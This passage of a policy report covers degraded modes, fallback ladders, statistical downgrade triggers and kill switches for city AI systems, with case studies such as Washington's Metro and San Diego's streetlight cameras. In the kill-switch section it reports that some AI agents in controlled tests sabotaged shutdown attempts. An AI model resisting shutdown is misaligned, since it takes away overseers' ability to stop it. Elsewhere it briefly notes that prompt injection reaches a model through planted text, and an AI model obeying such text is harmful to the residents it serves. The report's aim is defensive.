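*Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) simulated traffic on ten networks, without pedestrians, and measured how much worse learned controllers performed when conditions changed after training. Detector failure usually did less harm than the other sensing problems tested, and a delay in carrying out the controller's commands did the most. The paper also tried methods meant to help the controller cope, but in some cases of detector failure even the best method did worse than leaving the controller alone. A city therefore can't assume that such methods will let it avoid switching to a degraded mode.

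How much a downgrade lengthens waits depends on what the city runs instead. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) notes that researchers often compare learned control mainly with fixed timing, although most real signals use actuated control, the kind of local rules in the table. In the simulations in *SIGMA*, the average wait was 78 seconds under the learned controller, 100 under actuated control and 108 under fixed timing. Falling back to actuated control would therefore add 22 seconds to the average wait, and falling back to fixed timing would add about 30. Emergency vehicles would wait about a minute longer in either case.

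Language models can also fail by returning text that the signal software cannot use. In *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026), the software discards such output and falls back on a smaller prediction model, and a safety filter checks every action from either model. This fallback handles malformed answers but helps less with bad sensor data, because the smaller model also depends on traffic measurements.

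Another approach is to repair the data and keep the same controller. *MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that reconstructs missing or corrupted traffic readings before the controller receives them. In simulations based on real cities, this cut average travel time by about 13% when sensors had failed. The researchers also ran the system for 9.16 hours with physical roadside sensors and a commercial signal controller. It had a decision available 99.79% of the time, and none of its recommendations fell outside the signal plan. But the design relies on a separate detector to identify bad data, so it does not solve the problem of silent failures.

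Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation. Nguyen and colleagues say learned signal control is largely undeployed in real cities, and in their own tests some methods degraded sharply when crashes blocked lanes. They also cite a 2024 design that switches to a fixed cycle of phases when observations are poor. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), a review, recommends leaving fallback and hard limits to verified controllers and accountable operators until there is better evidence. That seems right given how little street testing there has been.

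### Ladders for a child-welfare score and a chatbot

Suppose a child-welfare office shows screeners a risk score beside each new referral. Referrals keep arriving even when the score is wrong, so the sequence of degraded modes has to end with people screening referrals without it.

| Mode | What the score still does | What replaces the rest | How long it can last | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
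| Full operation | Appears with every referral | Nothing | While checks pass | None |
| Narrower scope | Appears only where the fault has no effect | Screeners read the other files in full | Weeks | Different treatment for similar families |
| Earlier version | Appears, using the last version that passed its checks | A second screener reads borderline cases | Until its data are out of date | Old errors return |
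| Written rules | Nothing | For example, a same-day visit for any injured infant | Weeks | Unusual cases slip through |
| Full review | Nothing | Screeners read every file, most urgent first | Until the backlog reaches its limit | Overtime and delay |

The office can use the narrower scope only if it knows which families the fault affects. If it doesn't know, it should go straight to written rules or full review. It also has to reread the referrals that screeners closed while the score was wrong, because a downgrade affects only later decisions.

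Degraded modes are easier to provide for a city chatbot, since most residents can wait or phone. In full operation, the chatbot answers in its own words and books appointments. If it makes wrong bookings, the city can remove its access to the booking system and have it prepare requests for staff to confirm, for as long as they can keep up. If its answers are wrong, it can show unedited passages from the city's own pages. This mode could last for months and would mainly require residents to read more. The next mode is a menu of answers written by staff, which works until something happens that the answers don't cover, such as an evacuation. The last mode is a notice with a phone number, which works until the phone queue is too long.

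After a prompt injection attack, the city should switch straight to the menu, skipping the mode in which a language model selects passages. In that mode, the model can no longer write its own answers, but it still reads the text the attacker planted.

### Freezing when information is lost

Freezing keeps a system's last good settings and stops it from making changes. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, describes a version for data centres, optical networks and the energy systems that supply them. The design depends on telemetry (the measurements that equipment sends back) and a digital twin (a simulated copy of the infrastructure that tests each action before the system carries it out).

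If the system loses telemetry for a value that changes slowly, it uses a forecast with a wider margin of error. For a safety-critical value, it assumes a conservative limit. If there is no safe substitute, it stops optimising. The system flags each value as a fresh measurement, an estimate or a conservative substitute.

If the digital twin is unavailable, the system may not increase power use, move computing work or change network routes. If the software agents lose contact with the layer that coordinates them, each agent freezes at the last configuration that worked for all of them together. If no plan satisfies every constraint, the system postpones or moves whatever work it can and alerts an operator about the rest.

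Cruzes presents this as a reference architecture, not the result of a city trial, and some of the rules would need to change for city use. For example, a ban on increasing power use is sensible for a data centre that has lost its digital twin, but in a care home during a heatwave it would stop the building controller from turning up the cooling.

Freezing settings also works only while conditions stay roughly the same. Suppose a signal network freezes its green times at 3 p.m., at a setting that lets 700 cars an hour through on a main road. At 5 p.m., 900 cars an hour start arriving, so the queue grows by 200 cars an hour. If the road has room for 80 queued cars, the queue blocks the next intersection at 5:24. A stored plan that changes with the time of day would work better. Freezing the lamps themselves would be much worse, because one road would stay on red.

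Other designs let the system keep acting within limits. *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026), which concerns mobile phone networks, has the software take smaller steps and rely on live observations when its digital twin no longer matches the real network. When a safety check times out, *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) blocks high-risk actions, can let lower-risk ones through with a record for later review, and puts the whole system into a degraded mode if the timeouts continue. For a city, the difficult part is deciding which actions are high-risk, since blocking an ambulance dispatch can be more dangerous than allowing it.

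### Backups that share a weakness with the main system

Suppose the main system is out for one hour in 1,000 and its backup for one hour in 100. If the two fail independently, both are out at the same time for about five minutes a year. If one in ten of the main system's outages also disables the backup, that rises to about 57 minutes. Making the backup ten times more reliable would cut this by only about four minutes, so the city would do better to find out which dependencies the two systems share.

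A second copy of the same software doesn't help much, because it contains the same faults. *GURU* (2026) cites experience from nuclear plants, where software faults shared by identical copies are the main common-cause concern and the established defence is a backup with a different design. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes a similar point about learned components.

A backup with a different design can still share sensors with the main system, as the local rules in the signal ladder do with the learned controller. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) says that a safety case for a Simplex design must examine shared power, processors, memory, communication and timing, among other things. The monitor needs protection too. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the monitor and the simple controller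 run in every control cycle. If they share an operating system with the complex controller, a crash in that system can remove all the protection at once.

The shared weakness can also be a supplier. If a city's chatbot and phone agent use the same company's language model, residents who give up on the chatbot during an outage will find that the phone agent has failed too. Shelby points out that an AI system can be accurate, fair and well documented and still depend on one external provider with no rehearsed alternative. Backups can also become less independent over time. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) warn that everyday variation in how people work can gradually erode the independence of safeguards.

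### Not knowing which mode is active

Mode confusion, a term used in aviation, means that people believe a system is in one mode when it is in another. Suppose 40 cabinets in the signal network lose contact with the central server and switch to their stored plans, while the control-room screen still shows "adaptive" because that was the last message it received. An engineer enters new timings for a parade, and nothing changes at those 40 intersections.

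A screener in the child-welfare office who has seen hundreds of scores may take a missing one to mean low risk, when it means that nobody has calculated the risk. A resident who asks a chatbot for an appointment on Monday may also assume that it has booked one, even though it only sent a request to staff.

AI makes this harder because a failing system can look normal. Shelby compares the problem to grey failure in computer networks, where a component is neither fully working nor fully failed. A display should therefore show the mode the equipment last confirmed, and when, rather than the mode the control room ordered. The flags in Cruzes' design could help if staff can see them, since an engineer would then know that a queue length was an estimate. For the score, a message such as "no score available, read the full file" is better than an empty box.

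### Flipping between modes

A system near a threshold can switch back and forth between two modes. Jäger and colleagues describe the problem in safety filters, which adjust unsafe commands instead of handing over to another controller. Small fluctuations near the boundary turn the filter on and off repeatedly, which makes control less smooth and wears out the machinery.

Each mode change is also disruptive in itself. If a new signal plan disrupts coordination for three minutes, changing plans once a day disrupts only those three minutes, but changing every five minutes disrupts 60% of the day. A network that changes that often could easily perform worse than if it had stayed in either mode. Changing the lights too often can cause the same problem within a single mode. Max-pressure control is a simple rule that gives the green to movements with long queues before the intersection and short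 ones beyond it. The standard version can lose so much time to yellow and all-red that capacity collapses, so *LightSim* (2026), a traffic simulator, includes a version that changes the green only when the gain exceeds that loss.

The usual way to keep a system from switching back and forth between modes is to require stronger evidence for returning to a higher mode than for dropping to a lower one, and to set a minimum time in the lower mode. The wait should apply only to moving up, because a car that has to wait before braking can drive into water.

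## What evidence should trigger a downgrade

An operator who gets a warning rarely knows whether the system has failed. Downgrading a working system causes delay and expense, while leaving a faulty one running can injure people, so a good trigger is based on the relative harm of the two mistakes.

Let $p$ be the probability of a real fault, $C$ the cost of a needless downgrade and $L$ the loss that a justified downgrade avoids. Downgrading has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$ and an expected benefit of $pL$. It is the better choice when

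$$pL > (1-p)C, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If $C$ is 1 and $L$ is 50, the threshold is 1 in 51, or about 2%. The operator should therefore downgrade on a 3% chance of a fault, even though the system is probably fine.

Medical decision theory has the same rule for whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, although doctors have not widely used it. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give the version that Pauker and Kassirer derived, which is to treat when the probability of disease exceeds $1/(1+B/H)$, where $B$ is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and $H$ is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing $B$ with $L$ and $H$ with $C$ gives the same fraction. *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* calls the threshold the "indifference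 point", because acting and not acting have the same expected result there. The paper also assumes that the probabilities are calibrated. If only 1% of the warnings labelled 3% turn out to be real, an operator who trusts the label will downgrade too often.

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same uncertainty twice. Suppose one signal fault in ten leads to a crash, and a crash costs 500 units. The average loss per fault, $L$, is then 50 units, so $p$ should be the chance of a fault. If that chance is 9%, an engineer who keeps $L$ at 50 but uses the chance of a crash for $p$ will set $p$ to 0.9%. That is below the 2% threshold, so the engineer will wrongly leave the system running.

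The threshold also depends on whose losses count. An operator who bears the full loss from a downgrade but only a tenth of the loss from a fault would set $L$ at 5 and the threshold at about 17%. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight to the formula to reflect how much the patient minds each kind of harm. A city could do something similar by asking the people a failure would hurt.

### False alarms across a city

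Suppose a monitor checks each of the 200 intersections in the hypothetical city once an hour. The chance of a fault in any hour is 1 in 1,000. The monitor detects 95% of faults and gives a false alarm in 1% of the checks on healthy intersections. After an alarm, the probability of a real fault is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.087$$

This is about 9%, above the 2% threshold, so the operator should downgrade the intersection. On average, the downgrade saves 4.3 units and wastes 0.9.

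The monitor makes 4,800 checks a day, which produce about 48 false alarms and fewer than five real ones. If each false alarm puts an intersection on local rules for an hour, two intersections on average are needlessly degraded at any time, and few drivers will notice. If each one requires a two-hour visit from a technician, the city needs 12 technicians a day just for false alarms. A trigger that fires this often has to lead to a downgrade that causes little disruption and takes little staff time. For flashing red, $C$ might be 20, which raises the threshold to 29% if $L$ stays the same, so the alarm alone would no longer be enough to justify it.

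A second check can reduce needless downgrades. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* uses the same threshold to work out the order in which doctors should run several tests. Suppose the city follows every alarm with another quick check that is equally accurate and makes its errors independently. If it also gives an alarm, the chance of a fault rises to about 90%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 0.5% and the operator can leave the intersection alone. False alarms drop from 48 a day to one every two days. The two checks together miss about 10% of faults, up from 5%, but the expected loss from missed faults and needless downgrades still falls from about 60 units a day to 24. Most of this gain disappears if both checks rely on the same broken detector.

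Washington's Metro had far more alarms than its staff could handle. Its track circuits send a signal through the rails and report a section of track as occupied when a train's wheels divert that signal. The US National Transportation Safety Board found about 5,000 alarms a week for circuits that seemed to report a train where there was none, and about 3,000 for circuits that seemed to miss a train. That averages one alarm every 76 seconds. Metro classed both kinds as minor, and the software deleted any minor alarm that nobody acknowledged within 60 seconds.

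In June 2009, a circuit failed to detect a stopped train, and another train ran into it. Ruben Payan, an NTSB investigator, said that staff ignored the alarms "because of the large amount that were being reported" (Tyson, 2010).

A circuit that misses a real train can kill passengers, while one that reports a phantom train only delays them. A possible missed train therefore justifies stopping traffic on much weaker evidence, and Metro should not have put the two alarms in the same class. About 100 of the 3,000 circuits caused most of the alarms. Repairing those circuits would have removed most of the alarms, but managers gave such repairs a low priority, according to IEEE Spectrum.

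If every circuit under a train reported empty for 30 seconds, Metro's software removed the train from the controllers' screens without raising an alarm. This cleared more than 1,000 phantom trains a week, but it could also have cleared a real train that the circuits had stopped detecting.

### Detecting slow drift

The system that set Metro's train speeds used only current readings, without considering where trains had been a moment earlier. METRO Magazine's *NTSB issues safety recommendation to D.C. Metro* (2009) reports that after the crash, the NTSB asked Metro to check the readings in real time for trains that disappeared and to set up automatic alerts prompting staff to stop or slow traffic. Past readings also help detect gradual decline, when no single reading looks alarming.

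A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until chance is no longer a likely explanation. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives this formula for detecting a rise:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + y_i - k)$$

Here $y_i$ is how far reading $i$ lies above its normal mean, in standard deviations. The chart subtracts the allowance $k$ from the total $S_i$ at each step, so ordinary variation tends to cancel out. The total cannot go below zero, which stops a run of good readings from hiding later bad ones. The chart raises an alarm when $S_i$ exceeds a limit $h$. A second total, with the signs reversed, detects a fall.

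In a worked example with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, the readings normally average 50, with a standard deviation of 5. After the seventh reading, the mean rises to about 56.5. None of the next eight readings passes 65, the usual three-standard-deviation limit. But the running total climbs to 1.6, 3.0, 4.3, 4.98 and then 5.9, so the CUSUM raises an alarm at the fifth reading after the change.

With these settings, a CUSUM takes 10.4 readings on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while the three-standard-deviation limit takes 43.9. The CUSUM also gives fewer false alarms, one every 465 readings compared with one every 370. For a jump of three standard deviations, the simple limit is slightly faster (2.0 readings against 2.6), so operators often use both.

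If a city checks a risk score once a day, a CUSUM chart could reveal a decline in under two weeks, while the simple limit could take more than six. A city with a daily chart for each of 200 intersections would get about three false alarms a week. These figures assume independent, normally distributed readings, but traffic readings depend on the hour and on the previous reading. The city would have to compare each reading with the value expected at that hour, then measure the false-alarm rate on its own data.

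Lowering a CUSUM chart's alarm threshold, $h$, detects drift sooner but causes more false alarms. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives four standard deviations as a common setting. Repeating an ordinary statistical test works less well because false alarms accumulate. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023), naive accuracy monitoring gave many false alarms, while CUSUM methods kept the false alarm rate close to the intended 5%. A city can specify such a method in a contract by referring to ISO 7870-4, *Control charts*, which covers decision rules for CUSUM charts.

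*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) applies the idea to calibration, using likelihood ratios. Suppose a formula gives each person in a group a 20% risk of reoffending, and the operator wants to know whether the true rate has risen to 30%. Each person who reoffends adds $\ln(0.3/0.2)$, or 0.41, to a running total, and each person who doesn't subtracts 0.13. If the rate really is 30%, the total grows by about 0.03 per person, so it takes roughly 140 people to reach a limit of 4. Their outcomes may take years to emerge, so the operator should also monitor the formula's inputs.

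A CUSUM also needs a period of normal operation to compare with, which OXREC never had.

### When to enter and leave a degraded mode

The basic rule leaves out the disruption that a mode change causes. Let $c$ be the hourly cost of keeping a healthy system in a degraded mode and $l$ the hourly loss from running a faulty one normally. Let $s$ be the cost of each mode change and $T$ the number of hours the new mode is likely to last. If $p$ stays about the same during that time, moving down is worthwhile when $T(pl - (1-p)c) > s$, and moving back up is worthwhile when $T((1-p)c - pl) > s$. This gives two thresholds:

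$$p_{\text{down}} = \frac{c + s/T}{c + l}, \qquad p_{\text{up}} = \frac{c - s/T}{c + l}$$

With $c = 1$, $l = 50$, $s = 0.5$ and $T = 1$, the operator should downgrade when the chance of a fault rises above 2.9% and return to normal when it falls below 1%. The system should stay in its current mode between those thresholds. If changing modes causes no disruption, both thresholds are 2%. The gap between them grows when mode changes are more disruptive or the new mode is likely to be brief.

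A minimum time in the lower mode helps when the evidence changes quickly. In the earlier example of three-minute disruptions, a one-hour minimum limits the lost time to about six minutes an hour, because the network can switch down and back up only once. After the return to normal, the operator can make the CUSUM more sensitive by starting its total at half the limit instead of zero. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this reduces the average number of readings needed to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 to 6.35, and false alarms become only slightly more frequent.

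Frequent switching between states can also hide a real fault. Some of Metro's circuits alternated between vacant and occupied with no train nearby. According to IEEE Spectrum, the NTSB found that train operators had not reported the faulty circuit before the crash because brief losses of speed commands were common.

### Which triggers should be automatic

A trigger should be automatic when harm would occur before a person could act. Conflicting green lights can cause a crash within seconds, so a signal's conflict monitor acts without an engineer's approval. A drifting risk score causes harm over weeks, so staff have time to check whether the score or the population has changed.

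Automatic triggers also make sense when the downgrade does little harm and is easy to reverse. Suppose an engineer needs ten minutes to confirm an alarm that has a 9% chance of being real, and a real fault causes 50 units of loss an hour. Waiting for the engineer then causes an average loss of 0.75 units. If the degraded mode causes 1 unit of loss an hour, using it for those ten minutes causes a loss of only 0.17 units, so the system should downgrade first and let the engineer decide whether to reverse it. If the degraded mode causes 20 units of loss an hour, downgrading first causes a loss of about 3.3 units, and it is better to wait.

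A single false reading should not be able to disrupt the whole city. If all 200 signals went to flashing red whenever the central server reported a fault, one false alarm could jam every main road, and an intruder could cause the same jam on purpose. Each signal cabinet can safely act on its own measurements, but a citywide downgrade should require agreement between independent sources or a person's decision.

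Downgrades triggered by unfair harm are harder to automate because someone has to interpret the numbers. If disabled residents lose more electricity than others one day, the cause could be a fault, a deliberate policy or chance.

### The triggers in Right-to-Override

Mushkani's Right-to-Override has four monitors, which cover unfair harm as well as danger.

| Monitor | What it measures | Default trigger |
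|---|---|---|
| Disparity ratio | One group's harm relative to everyone else's, adjusted for a baseline such as demand | 1.2 or more |
| Hazard rate | Predicted hazards per hour | 0.0001 or more |
| Accessibility downtime | Minutes of lost access for a group within 24 hours | 30 or more |
| Service quality | An index tied to service agreements | At or below a level set for each service |

The defaults are illustrative, and Mushkani expects each city to set its own thresholds through deliberation and testing. Some would clearly need to change. A passenger with ten minutes of oxygen in a stopped lift would run out long before the 30-minute trigger. A hazard rate of 0.0001 per hour means one hazard about every 14 months if it covers the whole signal network, but about one every two days if it applies to each of 200 intersections.

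A gating algorithm connects the monitors to the fallbacks:

1. The controller proposes an action, and the software calculates the monitors.
2. If every monitor is within its threshold, the action goes ahead.
3. If any monitor has crossed its threshold, an escalation rule uses the readings to choose one of three levels.
4. The software logs the evidence, notifies the people concerned and applies the fallback for that level.
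5. It starts a timer and a review under the Deliberative Audit Method, Mushkani's procedure for reviewing such systems with the public.

At Level 1, a duty engineer can stop the system for up to four hours if there is an immediate risk, even before all the evidence is in. At Level 2, the municipality can pause it for up to 72 hours after a measure of equity, accessibility or service quality crosses its threshold. At Level 3, a civic board can hold it for up to 30 days if the harm is material, persistent or systemic. Level 3 also requires a public notice and a plan to reduce the harm.

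The algorithm applies a fallback as soon as a monitor crosses its threshold, but the accompanying policy requires a person or a board to decide on a level 2 or level 3 action. Harm builds up quickly in a power shortage, so it may be best to apply the fallback automatically and have a person confirm it within the hour. Another problem is that the escalation rule uses only current readings, so it cannot detect persistent harm unless a monitor already covers a longer period, as the accessibility monitor does.

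The algorithm has a timer but no exit threshold. Read literally, it would resume the original controller as soon as the fallback brought every monitor back within bounds, and the same problem could then trigger the fallback again. Mushkani's worksheet for trials before deployment includes a question about oscillations, so a city might catch this before the system goes live. Adding an exit threshold would not be enough, because the monitors would be measuring the fallback's results. The city would also have to run the original controller without letting it act and check what it would have done.

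Chance alone can also push the disparity ratio over its threshold. Suppose there are 100 protected homes and 900 others, and every home has the same independent 10% chance of losing power on a given day. The ratio would reach 1.2 on about one day in four. With ten times as many homes, it would do so on about 3% of days. A small city could use a CUSUM on the ratio, or wait for several high readings, before ordering a long pause.

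The ratio also falls when everyone else suffers more. An operator could meet the cap by cutting more power to other customers without giving any more to the protected group, so the city also needs a limit on total harm.

Mushkani's lemma says that if a fallback enforces a cap of 1.2 at every step, the cap also holds for the whole period. This assumes nearly all of its conclusion, and even the remaining inference can fail when the two groups need power at different times, as shown earlier. The lemma also does not cover harm before the trigger fires or show that a real power network can enforce the cap.

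### What the simulations test

Mushkani simulated a day-long power shortage in 15-minute steps, a community centre on a cold day, and a grid of 16 intersections.

| Measure | Original controller | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Power withheld from protected customers (MWh) | 49.72 | 14.22 |
| Power withheld from everyone else (MWh) | 26.78 | 62.29 |
| Disparity ratio | 5.61 | 0.69 |
| Discomfort for older visitors (hours) | 2 | 0 |
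| Building energy (kWh) | 6,920.5 | 6,997.5 |
| Mean pedestrian wait (seconds) | 102.8 | 54.6 |
| Median pedestrian wait (seconds) | 90.4 | 55.9 |
| Mean vehicle delay (seconds) | 48.2 | 54.2 |
| Mean deviation from bus schedule spacing (minutes) | 1.59 | 0.87 |

The traffic fallback starts when the median pedestrian wait near sensitive sites exceeds 60 seconds, or when buses become too unevenly spaced. The median wait was already 90.4 seconds under the original controller, which favoured vehicles but had not malfunctioned. The simulation therefore compares two policies and does not test recovery from a fault. The same is true of the power simulation, which uses biased cost weights.

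In the community centre, the scheduler lowered the heating at 20:00 although older visitors stayed until 22:00. Staff started the override by telling the system that people were still there. This is a sensible use of local knowledge, but a city can't learn from it how well an automatic monitor would work.

None of the three simulations measures how often a trigger would miss a fault or give a false alarm, which is half of what the cost rule requires. They do give a rough idea of $C$. Overriding the heating in an empty building would waste about 77 kilowatt-hours. Switching the signals to their fallback needlessly would delay each vehicle by about six seconds on average, but it would also save each pedestrian an average of 48 seconds. If the city values everyone's time equally and each vehicle carries one person, the fallback reduces total waiting wherever there is more than one pedestrian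 for every eight vehicles.

The median pedestrian wait of 55.9 seconds is also a little odd. The fallback is supposed to cap pedestrian reds at 60 seconds, so someone who arrives at a random moment during a red should wait about 30 seconds. The higher figure suggests that the simulation added up waits at several crossings or did not enforce the limit.

Mushkani mentions tests that vary the disparity and accessibility thresholds but reports no results from them, so it is unclear how much these synthetic results depend on the default thresholds. Mushkani leaves field trials to future work.

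### Priority for protected users

The disparity ratio under the power fallback was 0.69, which means other customers lost 1.45 times as large a share of their electricity as protected customers did. If the 1.2 cap applied in both directions, the fallback itself would have triggered an override.

There is a good argument for applying the cap in only one direction. The ratio counts every lost megawatt-hour equally, but losing power does more harm to someone who depends on a ventilator than to someone who can't heat their dinner. A city that wanted to equalise harm, and thought a lost megawatt-hour was 45% worse for protected customers, would choose a ratio of 0.69. For clinics, lifts and people with medical needs, 45% seems a modest estimate.

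The extra loss for everyone else was also smaller than you would expect from the figure of 1.45. If both groups had lost the same share of their demand, protected customers would have lost about 19 megawatt-hours and the others about 57.5. The fallback shifted 4.8 megawatt-hours of loss from protected customers to the others, which increased the others' loss by about 8%. A cap of 1.2 in both directions would have taken another 2.3 megawatt-hours from protected customers.

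The priority can still fail to protect the people it is meant for, because the fallback reserves whole feeders, the lines that supply a neighbourhood. Healthy people who live near a clinic may keep their power while a patient on an ordinary feeder loses it. A city could partly address this by keeping a register of home medical equipment and providing portable batteries to patients on other feeders. It could also set a lower limit for the ratio, such as 0.6, so that residents know how much extra loss they may have to accept.

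## What a kill switch has to stop

A kill switch has to stop a system even if the system's software is faulty or controlled by an intruder. Once an operator decides to stop the system, moving it to a degraded mode isn't enough, because it keeps acting in that mode and its own software often makes the change.

Recalls and bans are legal measures, and neither stops a machine by itself. A recall requires the manufacturer to fix a defect, but the product may stay in use. When Tesla recalled about two million cars over their Autosteer feature in 2023, it fixed them with a software update and every car stayed on the road, according to *The Law of Stop*. A ban forbids people to operate the system, so it works only if they obey. The US order that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

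### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three categories of stop:

- Category 0 cuts the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a stop under control, then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a stop under control and keeps the power on.

The standard's categories were written for machinery, but they are also useful for AI. A category 0 stop on a robotaxi at 40 mph would leave it rolling with nothing steering it. In a category 1 stop, the car would pull over before losing power. In a category 2 stop, it would pull over and keep its sensors, lights and phone link on, which would help a passenger who needs assistance. But the driving computer would still have power, so an intruder who controlled it could drive off again. It would be better to cut power to the driving computer and keep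 the lights, doors and phone link powered.

For an AI agent that answers a city's phones, a category 0 stop would cut off everyone talking to it. A category 1 stop would refuse new calls, transfer current ones to staff and then shut the agent down. In a category 2 stop, the agent could stop answering calls but keep transcribing them. The transcripts might help investigators, but not if the agent was stopped for leaking what callers told it.

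A controlled stop also depends on whatever carries it out, which may be the part that has failed. The operator can guard against this with a time limit. For example, if the phone agent hasn't transferred its calls within three minutes, a separate device cuts its connection anyway.

### What each cut leaves running

An operator can cut a system off at several points, and each cut leaves something running.

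| What the operator cuts | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| One action | A single command, such as one booking | The system, which may issue the same command again |
| One unit | One car or signal controller | The same defect in every other unit |
| A fleet | All of one operator's cars | Blocked lanes and passengers waiting for help |
| A model version | New decisions by that version | Decisions it has already made |
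| Credentials, meaning passwords and digital keys | Access to accounts and tools | The model itself, and any access through other keys |
| A vendor's service | Everything the vendor runs remotely | Equipment on the street and the data stored in it |
| Data collection | New recordings | Use of old recordings and copies |

Revoking credentials is especially useful for stopping AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a booking system. *The Law of Stop* explains that a model only produces a request, and an ordinary program then sends the email or changes the booking. An operator can therefore stop the action by revoking a key, closing an account or disconnecting the program, whatever the model outputs. In controlled tests, some AI agents have sabotaged attempts to shut them down, so agents should not have access to these controls.

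None of these cuts cancels work already in a queue. Suppose a benefits system has scheduled 400 letters suspending payments for 6 a.m., and staff switch off the model at 5 a.m. The mail program will still send all 400 letters, because it doesn't need the model. Staff therefore need a list of every queue the system can write to and a way to freeze each one.

### Tests of a working switch

A city can put five questions to a supplier that says its system has a kill switch.

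- Reach: does the switch end every way the system can act, including queued work and copies on other servers?
- Speed: does the last action happen before serious harm builds up?
- Independence: does the switch still work if the system crashes, sends false reports or loses its network?
- Protection against misuse: what stops a prankster, an intruder or a mistaken employee from using it?
- Known effect: who loses a service when the switch operates, and what do they use instead?

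The speed test should cover the time it takes to notice the problem and decide what to do, as well as the time the switch takes to act. Carlucci and colleagues examined a generic AI developer, reconstructed from public documents, and questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay was short enough given how fast AI agents act. In 30 minutes, a controller that makes a decision every ten seconds at each of 200 intersections would make 36,000 decisions, and even a switch that then worked instantly would not prevent them.

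Independence is hard to achieve when the switch is software. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, that could reprogram the safety controllers, the devices meant to shut the plant down safely. They found it only because it had accidentally shut down the plant.

The last test would have helped at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec in 2013. A crew had parked an oil train on a slope for the night, held partly by air brakes that needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed, but nobody had established that the brakes depended on it. The air pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people.

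### Streetlight cameras in San Diego

San Diego had a less dangerous version of the same problem. From late 2016, officials presented its "smart" streetlights as a way to save energy and count traffic, but by mid-2020 only the police were using the cameras. After the city council refused to fund the programme, staff asked the vendor, Ubicquia, to turn everything off. Voice of San Diego reports that the company turned off the traffic and environmental sensors but kept the cameras running for the police at no charge. The mayor initially agreed to this. According to Smart Cities Dive, the city's contract with Ubicquia had expired in June.

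In September 2020, the mayor ordered the network shut down. The cameras and streetlights shared one power supply, and cutting it would have left hundreds of the lights dark, so staff had AT&T disconnect the devices from the cloud. Ubicquia removed the city's credentials and cut its own service to the devices. The cameras kept recording and deleted their footage after five days. The city asked Ubicquia to reduce that period to zero, but the company refused to do so until the city paid its bill for the previous year. Ubicquia's chief executive offered to write a software switch and said the devices "were not designed for this originally".

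These cuts ended the police department's remote access, but the footage was still obtainable. In October, police in nearby El Cajon got a search warrant for video that might help solve a homicide. The city had no authority to pay for the data connection again, so it couldn't download the video remotely. City staff instead took down several devices and handed them over, according to a later Voice of San Diego report. Only Ubicquia could decrypt the recordings, and El Cajon police would not say whether they had recovered any evidence.

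Someone could approve of the warrant's use of the footage and still object to calling the cameras "off". A separate power switch for each pole's camera would have let the city turn it off without darkening the street, but the city would have had to ask for one when it bought the lights. California Insider later reported that turning off the original cameras had permanently disabled them. Any permanent damage must have come after the September 2020 shutdown, because the cameras were still recording that October. In August 2023, the council approved new cameras and plate readers on 500 streetlights, according to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023).

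### Licence-plate readers that came back

Evanston, Illinois, had trouble keeping its system stopped. The city used roadside cameras from Flock Safety to read the licence plates of passing cars. On 26 August 2025, it ordered the company to remove 19 of them, after Illinois' secretary of state found that Flock had broken state law by giving US Customs and Border Protection access. Flock took down 15 cameras in early September but then put cameras back, some near their old positions and some of a different model, according to SlashGear's *Cities Are Fighting Back Against The Law-Breaking Flock License Plate Cameras*. The city sent a cease-and-desist letter. It then covered the cameras with black plastic, according to Evanston RoundTable's *City covers Flock cameras while waiting for removal*.

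Flock disputed the city's right to end the contract, which could cost Evanston $145,500, according to Ban the Cams' *City could be on the hook for $145,500* (2025). *Evanston orders Flock to remove reinstalled cameras* (2025), also from Ban the Cams, cites an analysis of Flock's public data portal which suggests that some cameras kept collecting data after the city ordered their deactivation. Ban the Cams is a campaign site summarising other people's reporting, so this is a reason to check the cameras' logs rather than proof.

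Other cities have also used bags to cover their cameras. According to emails obtained by 404 Media, a Flock employee was unsure whether anyone could remotely disable the three cameras in Verona, Wisconsin, so the town put black bin bags over them. 404 Media also reported that Dayton, Ohio, covered its cameras because it couldn't work out how to stop using them immediately. But city officials said that all 72 cameras were already inactive and that the bags were there to reassure residents, according to Fortune (2026).

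A bag over a camera is a crude kill switch, but it works without the vendor's help, and anyone walking past can see that it's in place. It blocks new pictures but leaves the old ones on the vendor's servers. Cutting access to the data limits who sees the pictures but not how many the cameras take. One Flock customer quoted by News From The States, for example, had revoked out-of-state agencies' automatic access to its data.

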